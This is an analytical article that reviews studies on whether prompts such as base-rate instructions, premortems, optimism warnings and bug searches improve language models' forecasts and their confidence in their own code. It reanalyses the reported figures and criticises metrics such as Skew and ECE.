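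The order of the steps may explain this. Before the model reaches the frequency question, it has started from the base rate and adjusted for what is special about the case. Asking about 100 similar cases may return it to the reference class and undo part of that adjustment. With the invoicing app, a model might start from 40% for launches of this kind and go up to 55% because the developers have shipped a similar app before. It might then drop to 45% when asked about 100 similar launches, even though the question adds no new information about the app. The study reports only the final numbers, so this is a guess.

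Other combinations also failed to build on the first study. Combining the base-rate-first prompt with step-by-step reasoning had an estimated effect of zero in the mixed model, although each had looked helpful alone. The premortem combined with a prompt to imagine different scenarios scored slightly worse than the control, by 0.004. The best result came from a prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, the premortem, scenarios and the frequency question. Its improvement of 0.009 in the mixed model was not significant, and it was significant in the simple test only before correction.

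The second study used the same 100 questions, so it is a weaker replication than a study with new questions would be. If base rates happened to suit those questions, they would have suited them both times. That makes the lack of a reliable gain from combining the prompts more telling.

### A lower mean is not yet pessimism

We can't tell whether the fall to 38.4% shows the model becoming pessimistic, because we don't know how many of the 100 questions resolved Yes or whether Yes was good news.

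Schoenegger and colleagues do not report the share of Yes answers, but other question sets give a rough idea. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), 29.1% of 1,499 automatically generated questions resolved Yes, and the historical figure for binary questions on the forecasting site Metaculus is about 30%. ForecastBench has a different mix. Half of each new release comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half asks whether some figure, such as a share price, will be higher or lower than today, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Questions in the second half may resolve Yes much more than 30% of the time.

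Whether the prompts corrected or overcorrected depends on the missing share. The next table gives the signed gap, which is each mean forecast minus the share, for three possible shares. A plus sign means the forecasts were too high on average.

| If this share resolved Yes | Control | Base rate first | Base rate and frequency together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +15.3 points | +12.8 points | +8.4 points |
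| 40% | +5.3 points | +2.8 points | −1.6 points |
| 45% | +0.3 points | −2.2 points | −6.6 points |

With a share of 30%, even the combined prompt corrected too little. With 45%, the control was almost exactly right on average, and both base-rate prompts made the average worse. (The last column comes from the second study and its six models, so the columns are only roughly comparable.)

The accuracy results give some evidence about which row is closer. In the first study, the five prompts with the highest mean forecasts (47.0% to 47.9%) all had worse Brier scores than the control in the simple test, while the five with the lowest (42.7% to 43.5%) all had better ones. This pattern would make sense if fewer than 45% of the questions resolved Yes, since lower forecasts would then tend to score better. The premortem is an exception, because it raised the mean and still improved the score slightly.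 Results from ten prompts on one set of questions aren't conclusive, but they make the bottom row look less likely than the other two.

If going lower helped, could it account for the whole benefit of base rates? When every forecast falls by the same amount *d*, the Brier score changes by a predictable amount:

Change = d² − 2d × (mean forecast − share of Yes)

The base-rate prompt lowered the mean by 2.5 points, so *d* is 0.025. With 30% of questions resolving Yes, a uniform fall would have improved the score by about 0.007, less than half of the 0.016 gain in the simple test. A uniform fall would have produced the full gain only if about 12% of the questions had resolved Yes, which is implausible for this mix. So if the gain of 0.016 is real, some of it must have come from moving the right forecasts more than the others, which a user could not have done by subtracting 2.5 points from every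 forecast. But the true gain may be smaller, or zero, which would leave less to explain.

A separate problem is that whether a lower forecast is optimistic or pessimistic depends on the question. One question asked whether X, the social media company, would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and a lower forecast there is optimistic. Another asked whether a vaccine for a certain bacterial infection would exist by 15 December, and a lower forecast there is pessimistic. Borrowers and lenders want opposite answers about whether an interest rate will rise, and a temperature at a French airport is hardly good or bad. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists the templates behind such questions, including one on whether a country will have more conflict than usual, which comes from a source that Schoenegger and colleagues did not use. A more pessimistic model would give a higher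 forecast on that question.

To measure pessimism, a researcher would have to label each question by whether Yes is the better outcome, then check whether a prompt lowers the probabilities forecast for good outcomes and raises those for bad ones. Averaging forecasts across both kinds of question can hide this change. If a premortem prompt lowered the probability of every good outcome by ten percentage points and raised that of every bad one by ten, and the two kinds were equally common, the mean forecast would not move.

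The data questions also limit the evidence on decisiveness. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that the question does not always state today's value. A model without a weather report has little basis for predicting whether Clermont-Ferrand will be warmer next week than today, so an answer near 50% is sensible. The models gave their least decisive forecasts on the questions from economic, weather and share-price data. A project plan usually contains more information than such a question, so a prompt that brings out details might help more with a plan. The plan also gives the model more material from which to invent reasons for doubt.

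### Newer models

All six models date from 2024, so these figures show how older systems reacted. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* reported on software that searches for better prompts automatically. The improvement was statistically significant for GPT-4.1-nano and moderate for GPT-4.1, with none for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Prompts that worked for one model tended to work for others from the same company and less well elsewhere, although Metaculus calls this finding tentative. For a 2025 thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models review their own forecasts and revise their prompting strategies, but this did not improve the forecasts. Neither project isolates a premortem or a base-rate instruction, but both give reasons not to assume that a prompt's effect carries over to a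 new model.

Some newer prompts are worded to prevent overcorrection. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells its forecasting agents that they will be scored with a proper scoring rule and that "both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you". This is more balanced than a warning about overconfidence alone. In the 2024 comparison, however, telling the models about the Brier score did not improve their forecasts, and the estimated effect was slightly harmful in both analyses.

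The most recent evidence on base rates comes from a different kind of instruction. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compares asking a model for a single answer with asking it for five estimates, which are then averaged, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. The idea comes from research on people, where the average of a person's repeated guesses can be more accurate than one guess.

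Jhang's base-rate problems have exact answers. In one type, 1% of cases have some condition, a test detects 90% of them, and it wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The chance that a flagged case has the condition is then:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 8.3%

The models mostly avoided the common human error of neglecting the 1% base rate and answering far too high. In early trials, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, their direct answers were so close to correct that no format could remove much error, so Jhang dropped the base-rate hypotheses from the formal tests. In the full set of problems, asking for five estimates raised Sonnet's error by about one percentage point and lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's slightly.

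A later test, also registered in advance, used four smaller or open-weight models without extended reasoning. Averaged over the four, the mean absolute error on the base-rate problems was:

| Instruction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Give one answer | 5.05 points |
| Work through the arithmetic first | 0.76 points |
| Give five estimates | 7.75 points |
| Give five estimates with weights | 10.51 points |

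Asking for more estimates made the answers worse, and asking for weights made them worse still. The error barely changed when Jhang averaged the weighted answers without their weights, so the averaging method was not the cause. Five weighted estimates did help on problems where the prompt gave either success rates or failure rates and asked for the same overall chance of success. They reduced the average error from 7.89 to 2.13 points, but much of the reduction came from a single model, and working through the arithmetic removed the error entirely.

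Jhang also tried a prompt closer to a base-rate instruction in an exploratory experiment that presented the problems as short stories. The model had to write down a starting probability, then how far the evidence shifts it, then a final estimate. The average error of Nemotron 3.5, a large open-weight model from Nvidia, fell from 24 to 17 points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 16 to 25 and Gemma 4's from 11 to 15. These averages cover only eight problems on five answer scales, four of them unusual, such as 0 to 13, so the size of the changes may not carry over to ordinary percentages.

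All of these problems give the model the base rate, so it only has to do the arithmetic. The user of a planning prompt usually asks the model to find the base rate, which is harder. If the user of the invoicing app could say that 30 of 100 similar launches shipped on time, a current model would probably use the figure well. Jhang's results don't show whether the model would produce a sound figure by itself. They also come from small sets of problems that Jhang wrote. For the base-rate problems, the main results give the size of the error but not its direction, so they don't show whether the model's estimates were too pessimistic or too optimistic.

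One result from the formal tests does show a model becoming too doubtful. Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for five weighted estimates moved its answer about 11 points further below 100%. This may be because estimates near the top of the scale can only spread downwards, which lowers their average. But the same instruction moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer about 4 points closer to 100%.

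## Warning a model about its own optimism

If an instruction can move one model towards the right answer and another away from it, the effect of a warning about optimism should depend on where the model starts. Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench to measure those starting points. Its main part has 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, households, health habits, public policy and work projects, none of which states a base rate. For each scenario, sixteen models gave separate estimates of the chance of the good outcome and the chance of the bad one, usually ten times each.

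### What Skew measures

The two answers go into a score called Skew, with both chances in per cent:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

The paper's abstract gives the example of a model that assigns a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is 70 − 85 = −15, so the model is pessimistic by the formula. This label is odd because the introduction describes optimism as overestimating good outcomes and underestimating bad ones, and 15% looks like a low estimate of failure for a start-up. The abstract says only that the missing 15 points show a distortion, without giving its direction, so many readers of a paper about optimism will probably assume incorrectly that the distortion is optimistic.

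The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Success and failure now play the same part, so exchanging the two answers leaves the score unchanged.

| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | −15 | Pessimistic |
| 15% | 70% | −15 | Pessimistic |
| 60% | 50% | +10 | Optimistic |
| 50% | 60% | +10 | Optimistic |
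| 90% | 10% | 0 | Neutral |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | Neutral |

Skew measures how far a model's probabilities for the good and bad outcomes add up to more or less than 100%, so it measures inconsistency, not error against actual outcomes. It doesn't measure optimism either, because its sign stays the same when the good and bad outcomes are swapped. A model that favours whichever outcome the question names will get a positive Skew, even if it has no preference for good news.

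### Where the models start

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7. The differences between models are too large and too stable across repeated runs to be noise.

For six models, Cho and Koshiyama also give the two averages used to calculate the score. With these, we can roughly measure whether a model leans toward optimism or pessimism by averaging its stated chance of success with the chance of success implied by its other answer (100 minus the chance of failure). Unlike Skew, this figure changes when good and bad are swapped.

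| Model | Mean chance, good outcome | Mean chance, bad outcome | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

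(These averages come from a subset of five runs per model, so the Skew for GPT-5.4 is slightly below its main score.)

The implied chances of success are all within about five points of each other. Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both "optimistic" by Skew, give success a slightly lower chance than Sonnet does, though Sonnet is the most "pessimistic" model in the study. Sonnet stands out because it gives low chances to both outcomes, especially the good one. The table gives little support for the idea that GPT-5.4 needs the warning and Sonnet doesn't, which a user could easily conclude from reading that GPT-5.4 is optimistic and Sonnet pessimistic.

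### What the warning changed

Cho and Koshiyama tested their warning on one model, GPT-5.4. They report that its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (figures are rounded). They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0.

This compares two different quantities. A mean estimate is an average of answers, while Skew is the sum of two averages minus 100. The paper doesn't report the new Skew, and how far it fell depends on which answers went into the mean, which the paper doesn't specify. There are three obvious possibilities, and the averages in the table above show what the starting mean should have been for each.

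| Answers averaged | Expected start for GPT-5.4 | Effect on Skew of a 3.6-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes only | 54.2 | Falls by 3.6 if the answers about bad outcomes stay the same |
| Good and bad outcomes together | 54.9 | Falls by 7.2 |
| Implied chance of success | 49.4 | Unknown |

The claim of "a third" depends on the first row and on the assumption that the warning didn't change the answers about bad outcomes. But the reported starting value of 49.5 is almost five points too low for that row. The second row fits no better, and it would mean that the warning removed most of the Skew. Cho and Koshiyama exclude answers of exactly 50% from their main scores, but including them changes no model's Skew by more than 1.3 points, so the exclusion can't explain the gap.

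Only the third row fits. The match between 49.4 and 49.5 could be a coincidence, for example if the experiment used only some of the scenarios. If it isn't a coincidence, the warning made GPT-5.4 expect success slightly less often, but its effect on Skew is unknown. The averages might have gone from 54% and 56% to 47% and 56%, which would remove most of the Skew, or to 51% and 59%, which would remove none of it. Both changes lower the implied chance of success by about 3.5 points.

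On this reading, GPT-5.4 also had no visible lean for the warning to correct. Its implied chance of success was close to 50% before the warning and 46% after it. Without outcomes, nobody can tell whether the change was an improvement.

The effect was small. It would lower an 80% chance of the invoicing app shipping on time to about 76%. Adding a single sentence of context changed estimates more. When Cho and Koshiyama added a favourable sentence to a scenario, such as that the founder had ten years of industry experience, estimates rose by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. Larger changes aren't necessarily better, but these were at least based on facts about the case.

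### A strict instruction and twelve starting points

The same warning could push an already pessimistic model further from the truth. If Sonnet's estimates for good outcomes are too low and the warning lowered them by another 3.5 points, they would fall from about 43% to 40%, and its Skew would fall from −7.7 to about −11 if nothing else changed. These figures are hypothetical, because Cho and Koshiyama did not try the warning on Sonnet or Opus. No published experiment seems to have given an optimism warning to a model known to be too pessimistic.

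The nearest test, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used a blunter instruction. It had 12 models judge 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, which resemble project plans more than one-line forecasting questions do. The researchers took the proposals from papers submitted to a large conference and removed the results. They labelled proposals sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores for the papers, and left out those with scores in between. By this standard, 58% of the proposals were sound.

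Each model judged the proposals under a standard prompt and again under a strict one, with instructions to answer "low soundness" unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. On average, approvals of unsound proposals fell from 74% to 20%, but approvals of sound proposals also fell, from 92% to 36%.

The averages don't show that the warning's effect depends on how approving a model was to begin with. The next table lists the models from most to least approving, with figures calculated from the approval rates that Ho and colleagues report. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of sound proposals the model approves and the share of unsound ones it rejects.

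| Model | Approved, standard prompt | Approved, strict prompt | AUROC, standard | AUROC, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 43% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 45% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 25% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86% | 26% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
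| Kimi-Linear-48B | 85% | 48% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83% | 12% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 13% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Under the strict prompt, the six most approving models all became better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, and the four least approving all became worse. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the proposals under the standard prompt, exactly the share that was sound, and told sound from unsound better than any other model. Under the strict prompt, it rejected all 1,099.

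The pattern is partly mechanical, because a model that approves nearly everything already has an AUROC close to 0.5 and can hardly get worse. Models with the same initial approval rate can also respond differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 started at the same rate, but the strict prompt lowered Gemini's to 25% and Opus's only to 50%, and Opus improved more. GPT-5.4, however, initially distinguished good proposals from bad ones better than chance, and lost that advantage entirely under the strict prompt. It could recognise bad designs without the prompt. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, its approval rate for them dropped from 77% to 1%.

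The labels leave some doubt about how optimistic GPT-5.4 was at the start, because they came from conference reviewers who had seen the full papers, including the results. For 327 of the proposals, Ho and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to judge the proposal alone. These experts were stricter than the reviewers, and their figures imply that they considered about 26% of the 327 sound, while GPT-5.4 had approved 38%. By the experts' standard, GPT-5.4 was somewhat too generous, and a small correction would have been right. But under the strict prompt it approved none of the 327, a clear overcorrection by either standard.

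Unlike a warning, a strict default tells the model what to answer when in doubt, so GPT-5.4 arguably did as instructed. A milder sentence about optimism might have had much less effect. Also, none of the 12 models was too pessimistic to begin with, at least by the reviewers' labels. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction that helps an over-approving model can ruin the judgment of one that was roughly right.

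*CogBias* (2026) provides the one result on excessive negativity itself. It covers debiasing instructions for many separate biases, with accuracy averaged over three models. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 24.2% on questions about the illusion of control, the belief that one has more influence over events than one does. It fell from 30.8% to 19.2% on questions about negativity bias, which is giving bad information too much weight. Because the first bias is close to optimism and the second to pessimism, these results are consistent with debiasing instructions mostly making models more negative. But lower accuracy doesn't show which way the answers moved, and instructions also backfired on several financial biases that have little to do with pessimism.

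### Why a model's starting bias is hard to look up

The two benchmarks suggest that testing a model once for optimism won't settle whether to warn it, because its label from one test is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-5.4 counts as optimistic in OptimismBench but was the least approving model in *SoundnessBench*. Opus and Sonnet, which count as pessimistic in OptimismBench, approved more than 80% of the research proposals. The order may differ because Skew isn't really a measure of optimism, or because the tasks differ.

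Cho and Koshiyama reach a similar conclusion from their small pilot, in which they changed only the kind of question:

| What GPT-5.4 rated, from 0 to 100 | Skew |
|---|---|
| Chance of the good and the bad outcome | +10.0 |
| Importance of the opportunities and of the risks | +21.1 |
| Strength of recommendation for acting and for not acting | −37.4 |

They interpret the second row as a lean towards opportunity and the third as caution about acting. The formula supports neither interpretation, for the same reason as before. A Skew of −37.4 means that GPT-5.4's two recommendation scores add up to about 63, so it recommended neither option strongly. It could have given 40 to acting and 23 to not acting, which would favour acting. Likewise, a model gets a Skew of +21.1 if it rates the opportunities and the risks at about 61 each. Opportunities and risks can both matter a great deal, so those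 ratings need not add up to 100.

The pilot therefore shows that the wording of the question changes how highly models rate things overall. It doesn't show that models favour opportunities in one task and inaction in the other. To show that, Cho and Koshiyama would have to report the two ratings separately.

Their control items were 15 further scenarios whose text contained the relevant rate or enough to calculate it, for example that a graduate programme accepts 25% of applicants. The average Skew on these was 0.00, because the models reported the stated value. This fits Jhang's finding that current models handle a base rate well when the prompt contains one. The test is also easy, since copying 25% from the text requires no judgment. The invoicing app would be harder even with a known rate of 40%, because the user would want the model to adjust that figure for the two developers and their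 plan, and any optimism could return in the adjustment.

### Stock forecasts that stayed too high

A study of stock returns gives some idea of what happens when a model has to work out the base rate from data in the prompt. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock. They asked for the expected return in the next month, a low figure that the true return should fall below only one time in ten, and a high figure that it should exceed only one time in ten. They did this for 500 randomly chosen combinations of stock and month and got 485 usable answers.

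GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.00% a month. The stocks had returned an average of 1.38% a month in the data it was given, and they returned an average of 1.12% in the following month. The forecasts were 0.61 percentage points above the historical mean, a statistically significant difference. They were 0.88 points above the actual returns, but monthly returns vary so much that this gap could be due to chance. The forecasts were most optimistic for the stocks with the weakest records, and GPT-4o almost never forecast a loss.

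Chen and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt:

| Prompt | Forecast above historical mean |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 points |
| Think step by step | 0.56 points |
| Choose a suitable model for the data | 0.87 points |
| Consider human biases and avoid them | 0.58 points |
| Picture the whole range of returns; beware of upward bias | 0.74 points |

None of the changes removed the optimism. The last prompt is the closest to a warning about optimism, because it tells GPT-4o that stating averages directly "can introduce upward bias". Under this prompt, the low figure rose by about 0.9 points, the expected return by 0.1 and the high figure by 0.6. There is no sign that the warning helped, but the rise can't be attributed to it either, because the researchers don't test whether the prompts differ from each other and this one also asked for a mental histogram.

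With the original prompt, GPT-4o overestimated the average return but underestimated the chance of a very large gain. 19% of the actual returns were above its high figure, when about 10% should have been. Lowering every figure would have been the wrong remedy, because it would have improved the estimate of the average but made the high figure even less accurate. A planner could have the same problem with a model that is too optimistic about a typical launch but too doubtful that any launch could be a great success.

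Warnings worked better against a different error, expecting recent trends to continue. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the stock market would rise or fall over the next six months and measured how much the latest month's return influenced the answer. A general instruction to avoid human biases barely changed that influence, but a summary of research on this error reduced it by roughly a third. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) similarly found that telling a model to be a "sophisticated rational investor" did not correct the error, while a paragraph that named and explained it reduced the error without removing it. The prompts that helped contained more information than a warning about optimism does. They identified the evidence the model was overweighting, recent returns, and what else it should consider, such as a reversal of the trend.

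Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's optimism depended on how they presented the data. Its forecasts were above the historical mean when they showed it the past year as a bar chart of monthly returns, but significantly below the mean when they showed it the same year for the same stocks as a line chart of prices. The difference was about 1.8 percentage points a month, nearly three times the original excess of 0.61. They did not combine the charts with a warning, but if a warning lowered the forecasts, it would correct an error with the bar charts and add to one with the line charts.

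## Coding agents told to look for bugs before rating their work

Code either passes its tests or fails them, so researchers can compare an agent's estimates of success with a clear outcome on every task. Kaddour and colleagues did this to test a prompt, much like a premortem, that required an agent to search finished code for bugs before estimating the chance that the code was correct.

### Four points of view on the same work

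The researchers randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them. Other copies of each model then estimated the chance of success, with read-only access to the code so they couldn't see test results.

Some copies gave an estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code alone. Others followed the work and gave estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. The rest saw the finished patch, the complete set of changes. Under the standard prompt, they reviewed it and gave an estimate. Under the bug-search prompt, they first read "Your job is to find problems", and had to explore the code, look for flaws and report them.

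| Mean estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, bug search first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The bug search resembles a premortem because the agent lists faults before it gives a probability, and the instruction implies that there are faults to find. The main difference is that the agent can check a suspected fault against real code. In one task, an agent had to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return a missing identifier. It wrote a one-line patch that added the identifier to the list of fields the site fetches, but the patch failed. The standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance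 of being correct. The bug-search reviewer read further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch 25%.

A model doing a premortem on the invoicing app has no file to open that would tell it whether the app store will reject the first build. It can check the plan for gaps, but many of the causes it lists will be guesses about the world. (Access to the code doesn't rule out false faults either, since richer review prompts made GPT-4o reject more correct code in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).)

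Kaddour and colleagues tested the bug search only on finished patches. Having agents look for problems before starting work would have been closer to a premortem on a plan.

### Better calibrated, but still too optimistic

The bug search lowered the mean estimate by 13 to 15 points in every model, and both calibration scores improved. The last column gives the Brier score of a rater that ignores the code and always states the model's overall success rate.

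| Model | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +39 → +26 points | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +55 → +40 points | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +34 → +20 points | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.20 |

The signed gaps stayed well above zero, so the prompt did not overcorrect the average estimate and, if anything, corrected it too little. Even after the bug search, all three Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

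Overconfidence in failed patches also became less common. Across the three models, standard reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 45% for bug-search reviewers. Kaddour and colleagues report that 11% of the estimates for successful patches were below 30%, but that figure combines all their methods, so it doesn't show whether the bug search made such low estimates more common.

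Reviewers told to look for bugs also took an average of 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for a standard review. This makes it harder to tell whether the improvement came from the more suspicious instruction or the extra work.

A model can catch more faulty code by doing more work, even when its instructions stay the same. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review patches that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Of these patches, 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The researchers kept the prompt the same and changed only the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Those reviewers could run tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a longer neutral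 review would have been a useful control for the bug search, for the same reason that the human premortem experiments needed a group that only reviewed the plan again.

### Which estimates fell

Expected calibration error (ECE) can't show whether the reviewers got better at telling good code from bad. It fell by 0.12 or 0.13 in all three models, about as much as the mean estimate did. When nearly all estimates are too high, lowering each by the same amount reduces ECE by about that amount, even if the reviewers have learned nothing new about the code.

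To test whether the bug-search prompt lowered estimates equally for patches that passed and patches that failed, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted each task's bug-search estimate from its standard estimate. The estimate for the Open Library patch, for example, fell by 60 points. They then averaged the drops for each group.

| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | p-value for the difference | AUROC |
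|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The bug search lowered GPT's ratings of good and bad patches by almost exactly the same amount, and its AUROC didn't improve. The ratings were still more accurate on average, because they had been much too high before.

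For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, as it should. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the bug search gave these models a better signal, though they acknowledge that neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison includes only 27 successful patches for Claude and 22 for Gemini. Working back from the p-values gives a 95% confidence interval for the extra fall on failures of about −1 to 17 points for Claude and −6 to 32 for Gemini. The best guess for both models is that confidence fell more on failures, but the data can't rule out an equal fall on successes and failures.

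The formula from the forecasting study gives the improvement in Brier score that would have resulted if confidence had fallen by the average amount on every task. For Claude, that improvement is about 0.08, and the actual one was 0.10, so looking for bugs seems to have helped slightly beyond lowering confidence overall. For Gemini, both figures are about 0.14. Its confidence fell more on failures than on successes on average, but the changes may have been so erratic that the added errors cancelled the benefit.

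Kaddour and colleagues mention agreement between the three models as another sign of better judgment. They counted an estimate of at least 50% as a prediction of success. Before the work began, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those agreements were correct. With the bug search, they agreed on 44%, and 38% of those agreements were correct. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most tasks fail. Any prompt that pushes more estimates below 50% will therefore tend to produce more correct agreements, even if it lowers every estimate by the same amount.

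Claude's AUROC of 0.64 after the search was also no higher than before any code existed. In all three models, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than standard reviews of the finished patch. The differences are well within the margin of error, although Kaddour and colleagues present the result as a firm finding in their ICLR conference abstract. They suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one failed task, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing tidy code, the reviewer gave 82%. If a tidy project plan has the same effect, a user would do better to ask for the odds before asking for the plan.

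### Recalibrating the numbers instead

As an alternative to the bug search, Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's standard estimates afterwards with Platt scaling, which converts the original estimate *s* into a new one:

New estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The researcher chooses *a* and *b* to fit a set of past cases with known outcomes. Changing *b* moves all the estimates up or down, and *a* sets how strongly the new estimate depends on the old one. As long as *a* is positive, the tasks stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

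Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's standard estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Kaddour and colleagues take this as confirmation that the search gave GPT no signal beyond what recalibration could recover. They are probably right, but the better evidence is that GPT's confidence fell equally on good and bad patches. The low ECE doesn't support their conclusion because, with an AUROC of only 0.58, the best-fitting curve would be nearly flat and give almost every task about 35%, much like the useless model in the earlier example that rated all ten plans at 30%.

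The figure of 0.01 is also suspiciously low. Even a model that correctly gave each of 100 new tasks a 35% chance would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, because the number of successes varies by chance. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention a separate set of tasks for fitting the curve. If they fitted it to the same 100 tasks on which they tested it, the fitting would make the average of the new estimates almost exactly match the success rate. Cross-validation, where each estimate comes from a curve fitted to other tasks, could also produce a very low figure, so the figure alone doesn't show which method they used.

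A test on new tasks would probably still favour recalibration on ECE, since an ECE of 0.30 leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also supports correcting the scores afterwards. It compared three ways of prompting agents for confidence scores and found all of them too optimistic. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities.

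Planners have trouble getting enough past cases. If a user knows the outcomes of 20 similar tasks and the true success rate is 35%, the observed rate will typically be off by around 10 percentage points. A team that has launched three apps has almost no data for fitting a correction. Standard recalibration methods also need a number to correct, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) says they don't apply easily to free-form answers, which would include a list of risks or a schedule.

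A correction also applies only to the model and prompt it was measured on. GPT's standard estimates were about 38 points too high and Gemini's 55, so GPT's correction would leave Gemini's estimates about 17 points too high. Combining two corrections can cause the opposite error. Claude's standard estimates were 34 points too high, but if a user adds the bug-search prompt and still subtracts 34, the mean estimate falls from 47% to 13%, which is 14 points too low.

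A cruder correction, which needs no outcomes, is to take the lower of two estimates for each task, one made before the work and one from the standard review. Kaddour and colleagues found that this improved Claude's ECE from 0.37 with the standard review alone to 0.31, but AUROC stayed at about 0.54. Taking the higher estimate worsened ECE to 0.46 and raised AUROC to 0.65. GPT showed the same pattern. Kaddour and colleagues comment that the lower estimate is usually correct when the two disagree, but that is to be expected when most tasks fail. The higher estimate was better at telling good patches from bad ones in these two models.

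Another approach is to show the model its own track record. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding jobs in a row. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and could decline any job. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them, and left the earlier results in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. It could already tell jobs it could do from jobs it couldn't to some extent, and becoming more selective let it use that ability. GPT-4.1 barely changed.

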